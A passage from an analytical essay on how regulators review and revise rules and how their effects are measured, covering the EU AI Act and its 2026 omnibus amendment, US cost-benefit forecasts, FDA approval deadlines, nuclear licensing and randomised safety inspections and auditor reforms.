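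Congress funded much of the science behind the later changes. It gave the EPA considerably more money for particulate research than the agency had requested, and the National Academies helped plan a ten-year programme around the questions the coming reviews would have to answer. Such support for research seems to have been unusual. *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2016), the report of an International Risk Governance Council conference in London, also treats the air quality reviews as perhaps the best example of mandatory review, but it describes research as often the weaker part of adaptive systems, even at the EPA.

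The EPA has often missed the five-year deadline. It began several reviews only after opponents sued and a court ordered it to proceed. Still, by 2010 it had completed reviews for all six pollutants, tightening some limits and relaxing others. McCray and colleagues suggest that five years may be shorter than the science requires. But a statutory deadline was useful even when the agency missed it, because outsiders could sue to enforce it. The agencies that had only announced a review cycle in a policy statement were under much less pressure.

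By the government's own count, rules under the Clean Air Act produced about three-quarters of the benefits of all federal regulation, and one estimate attributed 90 per cent of those to the control of particulate matter. Together these figures imply that particulate control produced about two-thirds of the total, though such estimates are very uncertain. The benefits come from the limits themselves, and the EPA might have turned to limiting smaller particles without any duty to review. McCray and colleagues leave open whether it would have done so as readily or as quickly.

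Even a well-run review can cause problems elsewhere in the law. The 1997 change to the ozone standard did so because Congress had provided for revising the standard's numerical limit but not the rules that depended on it.

### Review duties and sunset clauses

Most members of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, have no general duty to evaluate their laws. Of the 38 members covered by OECD figures published in 2025, seven required periodic evaluation of all primary laws (those passed by a legislature), four required it for all major laws, 13 for some laws, and 14 for none.

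The OECD also scores the quality of each country's system for ex post evaluation. The average score for primary laws rose from 0.89 out of 4 in 2014 to 1.34 in 2024. Oversight and quality control was the weakest of the four components, at 0.25 out of 1. Over that decade the number of countries that gave officials guidance on how to evaluate rose from 10 to 26, but formal requirements to evaluate spread much less. The OECD warns that without such requirements governments may choose what to evaluate for political reasons, or wait until a rule has failed before evaluating it.

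The unkept American promises suggest that some countries with good scores review their laws less than their rules require. A country with no general duty to review its laws may also review particular ones often.

A sunset clause is a stronger device, because the law ends if nobody acts. At the London conference, Granger Morgan, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, recommended sunset clauses to stop outdated rules from becoming permanent. American legislators have used them for tax breaks, including those for wind and solar power. The clause forces a legislature to renew a law or let it expire, but the legislature can do either without having learned anything about the law's effects. Morgan thought that governments also needed to push for research.

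There is little direct evidence on whether sunset clauses improve rules. Frequent renewal is hard to interpret. A 1992 law that lets the FDA charge drug companies for reviewing their applications expires every five years, and Congress has renewed it each time. This may be because the arrangement works well, or because the FDA now depends so heavily on the fees that Congress cannot let them lapse. Short deadlines also don't ensure that a body is temporary. The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee and its successor lasted half a century.

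### Eight European laws and fourteen criteria

Between 2022 and 2024 the European Union (EU) adopted eight major laws on the digital economy. They cover data sharing (two laws), large platforms' market power, online content, the computer systems of financial companies, microchips, AI, and the security of connected products. A 2026 legal comparison coded all eight on fourteen criteria, in four groups that follow the steps of a revision in order.

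| Group | Criteria | Usual pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | A duty to collect data on the law's effects; real-time data from companies; machine-readable reports | Most laws have the duty, but only the Digital Services Act, on online content, goes far on the other two |
| Triggers | Indicators that show when to revise; a fixed timetable; whether action is mandatory or optional | Nearly all have timetables, but only the Chips Act and the AI Act have developed indicators |
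| Means of change | The type of procedure; the areas open to faster procedures; which parts can change; whether rules can become both stricter and looser | The European Commission can update technical parts quickly, but deeper changes need new legislation |
| Learning bodies | A body responsible for proposing changes; who may start a revision; consultation; impact assessment | Only the AI Act has such a body, and in every law only the Commission can formally start a revision |

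The Commission, the EU's executive, has to notice problems, interpret them and propose a remedy largely on its own. National regulators handle many of the individual cases, but none of the eight laws lets them start a formal revision.

The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, has the most elaborate review provisions of the eight. Every year the Commission must consider whether to change the lists of banned practices and of high-risk uses such as recruitment, credit assessment and policing. It must review most of the rest of the Act every four years. The evidence it must consider includes the resources of national authorities, the penalties they impose, the number of small companies entering the market and the progress of technical standards. A board of national representatives can recommend amendments, and the AI Office, the Commission's unit for overseeing AI, must develop a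 method for judging when changes in risk call for an update.

Some of these features matter less than the coding suggests. The comparison faults the Chips Act and the Cyber Resilience Act because their review clauses don't mention proposals to amend them, but the Commission can propose amendments to any EU law with or without such a clause. A law can also require data collection without requiring the data needed to judge whether it works. Three of the annual reports that the AI Act requires cover police use of live facial recognition and similar tools, supervised trials of new products, and the activities of an advisory forum. None would show whether the Act as a whole reduces harm.

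A law's text can show when a review is due, but not whether officials will do it carefully, whether legislators will pay attention to it, or whether the revised rule will work better than the old one. Researchers can partly check this for the AI Act because legislators have already changed it substantially twice, once as a draft and once as law.

### How legislators changed the AI Act

The Commission's draft of April 2021 sorted AI systems by purpose, with strict rules for medical diagnosis and few or none for harmless purposes. The drafters avoided narrow technical terms so that the law would not go out of date. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, whose underlying model could discuss a diagnosis, write software or compose a poem, and so had no single purpose or level of risk. The draft's broad wording could have covered a new kind of diagnostic system, but its scheme assumed that every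 system had a particular purpose. Legislators added a separate chapter on general-purpose models, with extra duties that depend partly on how much computation a developer used to train the model.

They could do this because the Act was still a draft. After adoption, the Commission would have needed new legislation to make the same change, because its faster powers do not extend to the Act's core definitions. New legislation can be quick when the institutions want it, though, as the second change showed.

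The second change was the AI omnibus, a single bill amending several laws, which the Commission proposed on 19 November 2025. The resulting law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. It moved the start date for the listed high-risk uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. According to its preamble, the dates moved because delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

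The Act's review provisions played little visible part in the omnibus. The omnibus refers to the annual review in explaining one change, a new ban on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The preamble cites the spread of such systems but no findings from a review. The ban was not in the Commission's proposal; the Council, which represents the member states, added it in March 2026, and the European Parliament's committees proposed a similar one. The omnibus left the review article unchanged. It also kept the rule that the Commission's powers to update parts of the Act last five years and then renew automatically unless the Parliament or the Council objects, which is close to the reverse of a sunset clause.

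The European Commission did not carry out a full impact assessment before proposing the omnibus. It explained in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) that the amendments were "technical in nature" and that there were no policy options to compare meaningfully. The Commission instead published a staff paper on the reasons for the changes and the likely savings. It also drew on three consultations in the spring of 2025 (718 responses), a call for evidence that autumn (513), and a panel of small companies (106).

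Niestadt (2026), in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for members of the European Parliament, compared this explanation with the Commission's own guidelines, which require an impact assessment when a proposal is likely to have a major impact or whenever the Commission has a choice between policy options. The Commission had such a choice about the delay. It proposed tying the start date to the arrival of technical standards, with a final deadline in case they were late. One industry association preferred fixed dates, and telecommunications companies wanted a full year after the standards were ready. The Council and the Parliament chose fixed dates.

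The delay also has a permanent effect, so "technical" is a poor description of it. High-risk systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A recruitment tool that goes on sale to private employers in early 2027 would have had to comply under the original timetable but may now never have to.

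The Commission estimated that its proposal would save up to €429.5 million a year in administrative costs. More than half of that, €222.75 million, came from removing companies' duty to make sure their staff understood AI. The final law kept a weaker version of the duty, so the largest item in the estimate is based on a provision that legislators changed. The estimate also leaves out any harm that the high-risk rules might have prevented during the delay.

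Critics objected to both the procedure and the content. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* argued that the Commission had presented substantive changes as technical ones and had not properly assessed their impact. *The AI Omnibus* (2026), from the digital rights network EDRi, concluded that the proposal "should never have been put forward" and that it emboldened industry lobbying. According to Niestadt, the EU's data protection authorities supported the general aim but opposed weakening the duty on staff knowledge and dropping the registration of some systems. The final law kept a simplified form of registration.

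The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, had already examined three other proposals for which the Commission cited urgency and skipped steps such as impact assessments and public consultations. In November 2025, the month of the AI proposal, the Ombudsman recommended that the Commission be predictable in how it applies its rules for preparing legislation and base even urgent proposals on evidence.

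There is a reasonable case for the delay itself, since companies could hardly follow standards that did not exist, and a long assessment might have ended after the deadline. The Commission had learned how implementation was going, but no one could have measured the effects of the high-risk rules, because those rules had never applied. In McCray and colleagues' terms, most of this was changing without learning. A broader evaluation of EU digital law was to follow the omnibus.

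### The case against easy revision

Many people who accept that rules go out of date still don't want them to be easy to change. Companies need to know what the law will require before they invest, and a regulator that can alter its rules at will can also use them arbitrarily. Rules that change easily are also harder to enforce. McCray and colleagues mention the question of whether it is fair to make someone comply with a rule that the agency may soon soften or remove. A company that spent heavily to be ready for the August 2026 deadline has some reason to delay its preparations for the next one.

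Each review also reopens the argument to lobbying, and large companies can afford to lobby every time. McCray and colleagues found little support for regular reviews on either side, even though reviews give groups that lost the first time a second chance. They speculate that companies prefer a poor but stable rule to a changing one, and that public-interest groups fear being outspent at every round. Kenneth Oye, one of the three researchers, told the London conference that established companies often like existing rules because they succeeded under them. These companies also worry that revisions will only make rules stricter.

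Supporters of adaptive rules reply that legal certainty depends on people being able to find out what their obligations are, not on rules staying the same. They argue that people can learn when and why their obligations might change from a published timetable with stated grounds for revision. They add that rules which never change have drawbacks too. IRGC gives the example of cast metal parts. Regulators once required extra metal in them to allow for uncertainty about the casting process. Engineers now understand casting well, but the requirement remains.

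The omnibus supports both sides. It shows how a late revision can upset plans and attract lobbying, but the change did not follow the Act's timetable, so it is mainly evidence against unplanned revision. Governments still revise rules without planned reviews, usually after a scandal, a missed deadline or a change of government.

Politics can still affect a scheduled review. In 2012 the US government set fuel economy targets for cars up to 2025 and promised a review partway through. By 2016 oil was much cheaper than officials had expected, which weakened the original economic case for the targets. Attendees at the London conference heard that the review might be politically difficult. In January 2017 the outgoing Obama administration finished the EPA's part of the review early and kept the standards. In April 2018 the Trump administration reversed that decision.

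## Before-and-after studies and natural experiments on regulators

A government that reviews its rules on schedule still needs a way to measure their effects. It can compare an agency's forecast of a rule's costs and benefits with the actual results, or look for a natural experiment, such as a new deadline or a change in a product's legal category.

### Forecasts and results

Before US federal agencies issue a major rule, usually one likely to affect the economy by more than $100 million a year, they must estimate its costs and benefits. In *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates*, Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000) compared regulators' cost forecasts with later measurements for 28 rules, mostly American rules on pollution and workplace safety. Regulators had overestimated the total cost of 14 rules and underestimated only three.

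Many of the rules also achieved less than the agency had expected, which can make a forecast of total cost look too high even when the forecast cost per unit is right. In an example adapted from the paper's working version (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999), a rule requires 100 factories to cut their emissions from 100 units a day to 25, at a cost of $200,000 each. The regulator forecasts a total cost of $20 million for a cut of 7,500 units a day, or about $2,700 a unit. If half the factories ignore the rule, the total cost is only $10 million, but the cut is also half as large, so each unit still costs about $2,700.

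The working version covered 25 rules. Agencies had overestimated the reduction from nine of them and underestimated it for four. Their estimates of cost per unit showed less bias. The EPA's were too high for three rules, too low for four and about right for four, and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had a similar record. Harrington and colleagues therefore rejected the theory that these agencies understate costs to get their rules adopted.

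Regulators also find it hard to foresee how people will adapt. When American officials were setting a limit for the chemical hexachlorobenzene in cattle, they expected that farmers would have to destroy at least 17,000 animals, but farmers took precautions and destroyed three. When the EPA estimated the cost of giving up chlorofluorocarbons in 1986, no company could make the refrigerant HFC-134a commercially, but from 1991 most new American car air conditioners contained it.

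Agencies overestimated costs most often for rules that used economic incentives, such as tradable pollution permits, which leave companies free to find the cheapest method. They did so for seven of the eight such rules in the sample. These rules are a tiny share of all regulation but are overrepresented in the sample, probably because economists like studying them and can easily get the data. According to Legal Planet's *Misestimating Regulatory Costs* (2022), the EPA drew a similar lesson about flexibility when it reappraised its mercury rule.

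The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which reviews federal rules for the president, extended the comparison to benefits in its *2005 Report to Congress on the Costs and Benefits of Federal Regulations*. The report covers 47 rules from 1975 to 1996 and counts a forecast as accurate if the later figure was within 25 per cent of it.

| Forecast | Accurate | Too high | Too low | Not measured later |
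|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 18 | 19 | 2 | 8 |
| Costs | 12 | 16 | 12 | 7 |
| Benefits relative to costs | 11 | 22 | 14 | 0 |

Twelve of the 18 accurate forecasts of benefits were for pesticide bans, where the benefit was measured as the amount of pesticide withdrawn, so the forecast was almost certain to be accurate. Among the other rules, agencies overestimated benefits about three times as often as they estimated them accurately. Agencies overestimated costs slightly more often than they underestimated them, entirely because of six energy standards for household appliances, whose prices fell faster than the Department of Energy had predicted. Without those six rules, there were 12 overestimates of cost and 12 underestimates.

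OMB pointed out that organisations tend to produce information that favours their own plans. This tendency could explain the inflated benefits, as could weak enforcement. In the earlier study, rules had been better value for money than forecast about as often as they had been worse. The results differ partly because of the choice of rules. OMB left out nine of the earlier cases because no US federal agency had made the forecast, and seven of those rules had turned out to be better value than expected. Later work at Resources for the Future, the research institute that had published the 1999 paper, examined the benefits of 22 rules or requirements. The Cato Institute's *Presume Much* reports that regulators had overestimated the benefits of ten and underestimated those of six.

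None of these samples is representative. OMB's 47 rules were less than a tenth of the major rules of the period, and OMB could not tell why researchers had chosen to study those rules. The investigators also had a stake in the results. OMB's job is to scrutinise what the agencies propose, while the EPA paid for part of the 1999 paper and Morgenstern was on leave from the agency.

A decision can be sound even when the forecast behind it was wrong. Officials overstated how many lives airbags would save by a factor of three or more, but airbags were still a relatively good investment in safety.

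The later measurement can also be wrong, because it depends on a guess about what would have happened without the rule. In November 2000 OSHA issued an ergonomics rule to prevent muscle and joint injuries at work. The agency predicted that such injuries would fall from about 647,000 to 517,000 after ten years. Congress and the president cancelled the rule in March 2001, before it took effect, but by 2003 the number had fallen to about 435,000 anyway. If the rule had survived, anyone making a simple before-and-after comparison would have credited it with preventing more than 200,000 injuries. OMB suggested that the rule would have been counterproductive, but nobody can know that either.

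### Why agencies seldom look back

OMB believed that most major rules since 1981 had never had their costs and benefits checked afterward. No general law required such a check. Harrington and colleagues add that an agency has little reason to do one voluntarily, because a study uses scarce money and may embarrass the people who commissioned it.

The data for a before-and-after study may not exist by the time anyone wants to do one. An evaluator needs to know the conditions before the rule and, ideally, what happened to companies the rule did not cover. Agencies rarely collect either. American law also makes an agency justify any survey of companies and open it to public comment. Two reviewers of the White House report suggested writing data collection into each major rule from the start. Without such data, people rely on anecdotes. Harrington and colleagues consulted more than fifty experts,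 and several named rules they thought had turned out much cheaper or more expensive than forecast, but no detailed study could be found for some of these rules.

One exception is the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which McCray and colleagues use as an example of learning without changing. It had the best forecasting record of the agencies in OMB's sample, so its studies of old rules may at least have helped it make better predictions about new ones.

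### Drugs approved just before a deadline

In 1992, Congress allowed the FDA to charge fees for reviewing drugs, and in exchange the agency agreed to review 90% of drugs by set deadlines. The deadline was six months for drugs that promised a significant advance and 12 months (ten after 1997) for the rest. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

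In March 2008 Daniel Carpenter, with Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn, reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that hurried drug approvals might lead to more safety problems. Of the drugs approved shortly before a deadline, 14 per cent later had a severe safety problem, compared with 3 per cent of other drugs. This meant withdrawal from the market or a "black box" warning, the strongest kind on an American drug label.

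The FDA replied that it could not reproduce these numbers. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* also quotes an agency official's objection that the vast majority of new drugs are approved at or just before the deadline. If so, the drugs approved at other times would be an unusual comparison group. Carpenter conceded that the team had omitted four or five black box warnings, said that the FDA had missed many itself, and released the raw data. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected rates as 15 per cent of 88 drugs approved near the deadline (about 13) and 5 per cent of 226 others (about 11). The rate was still higher for drugs approved near the deadline, but by a factor of three rather than nearly five.

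It is harder to tell whether the deadline caused the problems. A reviewer with doubts about a drug may keep asking questions until time runs out. That drug would reach the market just before the deadline and might have problems afterwards, even if six more months of review would have changed nothing.

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, tried to deal with this using a longer record. They first showed that the deadlines had changed the agency's timing. Once the six-month limit applied, an important drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth, a peak that did not exist before 1992. They then followed 337 drugs, adjusting for the disease treated, the year, the drug's novelty and the company's experience. The odds of a new black box warning were 3.3 times as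 high for drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline, and the odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.9 times as high. They also compared these drugs with ones approved at the same stage of review before deadlines existed. But the two groups may have contained different mixtures of drugs, because the deadlines forced decisions on some doubtful drugs that reviewers would once have held for another year.

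Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli objected in *Time Enough for Safety* that the analysis left out obvious differences between the drugs and still contained errors. When they corrected the data and accounted for those differences, the link was no longer statistically significant. Nardinelli was an FDA economist, so each side of the dispute was defending its own earlier work.

A separate study also suggests that rushing is dangerous, but casts doubt on the official deadlines as the cause. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that approvals surge in December, at the ends of months and before national holidays, and that drugs approved in these surges are associated with more hospitalisations and deaths. December accounted for 18.6 per cent of all approvals in data from the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea,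 according to the Cato Institute's *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA rush to meet drug approval deadlines doubles adverse patient effects* reports that the statutory deadlines did not explain the pattern. It also reports the FDA's reply that almost 40 per cent of its approvals came in December during the 1980s and up to 1992, and that they have been more spread out since. The deadlines may therefore have replaced one rush with another, in which case the years before 1992 are a poor example of unhurried review.

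Even a proven link would not show that the deadlines did more harm than good. That would require comparing the harm with the benefit patients gained from getting effective drugs sooner.

### Medical devices in a lighter class

The FDA puts medical devices into three classes. For a Class III device, a company generally needs clinical evidence and full approval, which costs about $75 million on average. For a Class II device, it usually has to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, which costs about $24 million on average. For a Class I device, it generally has to do little more than register the factory. Both averages come from a survey of mostly young companies.

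The FDA sometimes moves a whole type of device to a lower regulatory class. In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers (2025) used such moves between 1980 and 2015 as natural experiments. The method, called difference-in-differences, measures the change in the reclassified devices and subtracts the change over the same years in similar devices that were not reclassified. It works only if the two groups would have followed the same path without the reclassification. Rogers found that they had followed the same path before the moves, and excluded moves out of Class III that companies had requested, since a company might make a request just when it has a new product ready.

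After medical devices such as soft contact lenses moved from Class III to Class II, patent filings and submissions to the FDA rose by 140 to 315 per cent, and the number of companies entering the device market for the first time rose by 600 per cent. Serious adverse events rose slightly, but the increase was not statistically significant. After devices such as ventilator tubing moved from Class II to Class I, patents rose modestly and first-time entrants rose by 72 per cent. Prices for outpatient procedures that used the devices fell by 32 per cent, and serious adverse events also fell.

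Rogers attributes the surprising fall in harm to the threat of lawsuits. Companies that met Class II requirements could often use this as a defence when injured patients sued. In Class I they lost the defence and had more reason to be careful. The fall was concentrated among large companies, which fits this explanation because a small company can escape a big award by going bankrupt. A later round of deregulation, which came after the defence had already gone, had no detectable effect on safety. The study therefore compares control through regulatory review with control through lawsuits, and does not show what would happen if a government removed review where nobody could sue, or where the harm was larger than any company could pay for.

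Percentages this large partly reflect small starting numbers. Fiedler, a health economist at the Brookings Institution, critiqued an earlier version of the paper in *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, which puts the increase after a move to Class II at 2.3 new devices a year, from a base of 0.5. Fiedler was more worried about the safety data. The FDA's database of adverse events began to take reports from hospitals and other users in 1991, from distributors in 1993 and from manufacturers in 1996, and many of the moves to Class I happened around then. If the new sources covered the two groups of devices unequally, the changes in reporting could explain the apparent fall in harm.

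Fiedler also doubted that the results apply to other Class III devices, because the devices the FDA chose to downgrade had a very different profile. Rogers likewise limited the finding to established technologies. When it is not yet known how a device can fail, lighter review may encourage invention but also raise the risk.

### Firms in the UK sandbox

A regulatory sandbox lets a company try a new product on real customers for a limited time, under supervision and with some rules relaxed. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority opened the first well-known one in 2016, and many others have since copied it. A 2020 study by Giulio Cornelli and co-authors for the Bank for International Settlements compared financial technology firms that entered the UK sandbox with similar firms that did not. Entry was associated with raising 15 per cent more capital and with a 50 per cent higher probability of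 raising any.

The authority admits firms that it thinks have promising ideas, and investors would probably have liked those firms anyway. Cornelli and co-authors reduced this selection problem by comparing early entrants with firms that the authority admitted in later groups. This is a better comparison than one with rejected applicants, though it cannot rule out that the first groups were the strongest.

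The capital firms raise is also an odd measure of a regulator's success. Investors may take admission to the sandbox as an official endorsement and move money from firms outside it, leaving total investment unchanged. The main results don't measure whether customers lost money or whether the authority wrote better rules after watching the trials.

### Whether nuclear licensing has been too cautious

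Critics of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) argue that it has made reactors so slow and expensive to build that the country has burned more coal and gas. President Trump made this case in his May 2025 executive order on the commission with a before-and-after comparison: between 1954 and 1978 the government authorised 133 reactors that companies later completed, but only two of those authorised since had entered commercial operation.

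Too much else changed in the same years for this to show the regulator's effect. Growth in electricity demand slowed after 1973, borrowing became more expensive, and utilities cancelled many reactors that already had permits. Later, cheap natural gas undercut new plants.

Studies of nuclear construction costs attribute part of the increase to regulation. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues, in a 2020 paper in the journal *Joule*, traced American costs over five decades. More than half of the rise between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" items, such as the supervision of workers, rather than reactor hardware. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, only partly because of safety rules. At recent plants, labor productivity was as low as a thirteenth of what the industry had expected. The NRC's share of the increase cannot be calculated precisely from these figures,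 because inspections and paperwork also require supervisors, and a rule that changes during construction can force crews to redo finished work.

Comparisons between countries have a similar weakness. In 2016, Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus compiled the costs of 349 reactors in seven countries. They found that costs had risen much less in most countries than in the United States, and had fallen in South Korea. Rising costs are therefore not inevitable with nuclear technology. But South Korea also built standard designs one after another, with the same companies and steady state support. Researchers cannot separate the effects of these practices from those of regulators' conduct by comparing only seven countries.

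Two of OMB's 47 rules came from the NRC, and the evidence on them is also inconclusive because nobody measured both the costs and the benefits of either rule. A 1984 rule on reactors that fail to shut down automatically cost about half of what the commission had forecast, and a 1988 rule on losing all mains power produced slightly more benefit than forecast.

Congress and the president changed the NRC without waiting for better evidence. The ADVANCE Act of July 2024 required the agency to rewrite its mission statement to include licensing reactors efficiently and not unnecessarily limiting the civilian use of nuclear energy. This addresses the bias towards refusal in a body whose only duty is safety. The Act also cut the hourly fees for companies seeking licences for advanced reactors. The 2025 order went further by setting an 18-month limit for decisions on new reactors, requiring a wholesale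 revision of the NRC's rules by November 2026, and directing the commission to reconsider its assumption that even the smallest dose of radiation carries some risk. In June 2025 the president dismissed one of the commissioners, Christopher Hanson, which made the agency less cautious and less independent of the White House.

Licensing has become faster. In December 2025 NRC staff finished their safety review of TerraPower's planned reactor in Wyoming. The review took about 18 months instead of the planned 27, and the commission granted the construction permit in March 2026. But the NRC had begun to speed up before either reform. In December 2023 it gave Kairos Power a permit for a test reactor in Tennessee, about two years after accepting the application. Permit speed is also a measure of output rather than of the outcome that matters most, the safety of the reactors, which no one can observe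 until they have run for many years.

### Too few disasters to compare

A study of catastrophes would have far less data than Carpenter's first study, which had more than 300 drugs, a public record of warnings and withdrawals, and a comparison group of drugs approved at other times. Even that study contained only about two dozen severe safety problems, and a handful of missing warnings was enough to start a long dispute.

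Suppose two countries each have 100 hazardous sites. In the first, every site has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster each year. In the second, a better regulator has halved that chance. We can expect one disaster every 10 years in the first country and one every 20 years in the second. After 200 years the likely totals are 20 and 10, a difference that would still not meet the usual standard for statistical significance. Both the technology and the regulators would have changed many times by then.

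A comparison group may also be impossible to find. An engineered virus that escapes in a country with weak rules can kill people in a country with strict ones, so the strict regulator's record depends partly on other countries' rules. After a serious accident, a government often tightens the rules for every site at once, as the United States did after Three Mile Island, leaving no site under the old rules for comparison.

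When disasters are too rare to count, researchers can count smaller failures, such as a backup generator that does not start, and calculate how often several would coincide. No American reactor had melted down for lack of power, so the benefit of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rule on power failures had to be calculated as a reduction in risk. Such calculations help when small failures and disasters have the same causes. But a regulator could improve its figures every year by eliminating common faults and still overlook the rare combination that destroys a plant.

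## Randomised experiments on inspections and audits

Critics could dispute many of the before-and-after comparisons because somebody had chosen which cases to treat differently. In a randomised experiment, researchers or officials draw lots instead. If a regulator selects factories for inspection this way, the inspected and uninspected factories will on average be alike in everything except inspection, including things nobody measured. The uninspected factories then provide the missing counterfactual, which is roughly what would have happened to the inspected ones without inspection.

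Workplace safety data show why random assignment matters. Inspectors often go where there has been an accident or a complaint, so inspected workplaces tend to have more injuries than others, even though the inspections did not cause them. Comparing injury rates before and after an inspection can instead make inspections look more effective than they are. A sudden rise in injuries may prompt an inspection, but rates usually fall after such a rise whether or not an inspector comes.

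Regulators still seldom agree to randomise. An inspector may have to pass over a factory that looks dangerous and visit one that looks safe. If rules are assigned at random, competing companies face different obligations and may call this unfair. An agency also risks showing publicly that its programme does not work.

### Safety inspections in California

From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, chose some workplaces in dangerous industries at random for inspection. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of the inspected firms with 409 that were eligible but not chosen. They matched each inspected firm with one from the same industry and region, picking the closest in size when there were several candidates. All the firms had a single site and at least ten employees.

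The researchers counted injuries using claims on workers' compensation insurance rather than the injury logs that firms must keep. Inspectors often find gaps in these logs and order firms to fill them, so an inspection can raise the number of recorded injuries even if no more workers are hurt.

Inspected firms had 9.4 per cent fewer injuries than the comparison firms, and their injury costs were 26 per cent lower. The average injury therefore cost about 18 per cent less, so inspections may have prevented a larger share of serious injuries than of minor ones. The improvement appeared to last at least five years, the longest period studied.

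The study provides good evidence on whether businesses lost jobs, but weaker evidence on whether they lost sales. The 95 per cent confidence interval for employment (roughly, the range of effects compatible with the data) ran from a fall of 0.5 per cent to a rise of 5.8 per cent. The interval for sales ran from a fall of 8.4 per cent to a rise of 8.8 per cent, so the study could have missed a sizeable fall in sales.

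In testimony to Congress under the same title, Levine (2012) estimated that each inspection saved about $230,000 in medical costs and lost production and earnings over five years. The estimate assumes that all the costs of injuries fell by the same 26 per cent as insurance costs. Levine also warned that the study did not cover inspections that follow complaints or accidents, which make up about half of American safety inspections. He complained that so little rigorous evidence existed 40 years after the federal agency, OSHA, was founded.

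The study measured the effect of an inspection rather than the effect of having a safety regulator, because the comparison firms worked under the same rules and knew that an inspector might come. If that threat makes every firm more careful, comparing inspected with uninspected firms will not show the improvement.

The same team later studied a federal programme for workplaces with two to four times the average injury rate. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* describes the study as a large, multi-site trial. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, a conference paper on OSHA, reports that randomly assigned inspections led to 9 per cent fewer serious injuries and illnesses over the next five years. It also estimates that OSHA could have prevented 66 per cent more injuries at inspected sites, at no extra cost, by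 inspecting the workplaces where a statistical model predicted the largest benefit. The 66 per cent figure comes from a simulation, and only a further trial could confirm it.

### Extra inspections in Gujarat

Random inspections achieved much less in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment run with the environmental regulator, which doubled inspections at one group of plants and was required to assign the extra visits at random. These plants complied with pollution limits only slightly more than the others.

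The regulator already sent its inspectors where it expected the worst pollution. Half the plants received less than one inspection a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest might receive ten. The extra random visits found fewer extreme violators than the visits officials chose. As a hypothetical example, suppose 5 plants in 100 pollute heavily enough to be worth punishing. A random visit has a 5 per cent chance of finding one. If inspectors can narrow the search to 20 plants that include 4 of those 5, each visit has a 20 per cent chance.

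Duflo and colleagues estimated that inspections chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections. The estimate comes from a model fitted to the experiment's data, because the experiment added random inspections rather than replacing chosen ones. If the estimate is right, regulators have a good reason to resist choosing inspections at random. They can limit the loss by randomising only additional inspections, as in Gujarat, or by selecting at random only among dangerous workplaces, as in California.

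California's inspections may also have worked better because employers save money when fewer workers are hurt, while a textile mill usually gains nothing from discharging cleaner water. A mill has to expect a penalty before it will cut its pollution, so the regulator must know what the mill is discharging, and the Gujarat regulator had poor information about pollution.

### Changing who chooses and pays the auditor

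Some of the regulator's information came from private auditors. Under a 1996 court order, highly polluting plants in Gujarat had to hire a certified auditor, who measured their emissions on three visits a year and reported to the regulator. An auditor could lose certification for inaccurate reports and could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But the plant chose and paid its auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average (roughly $480), although a proper audit of a textile mill cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the required measurements.

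Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement on all 473 plants that were eligible in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. For two years, 240 plants kept the old system and 233 had a new one with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees.
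- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to recheck 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the rechecks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked some plants under the old system and found the auditors' reports unreliable. For airborne particles, auditors had reported that 93 per cent of plants met the limit, with 73 per cent of readings between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The rechecks found only 19 per cent of plants in that range and 59 per cent over the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as compliant.

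Suspicious results near a pass mark also occur outside India and outside factories. In *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, Pierce and Snyder found a sharp break at the pass mark in vehicle emissions tests. When the state tightened its standards, more than half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed immediately.

Under Gujarat's new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent, to roughly 5 per cent of readings. Audit firms working under both systems at the same time reported more pollution at plants in the new one, so the reform changed how the same auditors behaved and did not simply attract more honest ones. Some false reporting continued. For airborne particles, 39 per cent of audit readings under the new system were still just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent of the rechecks.

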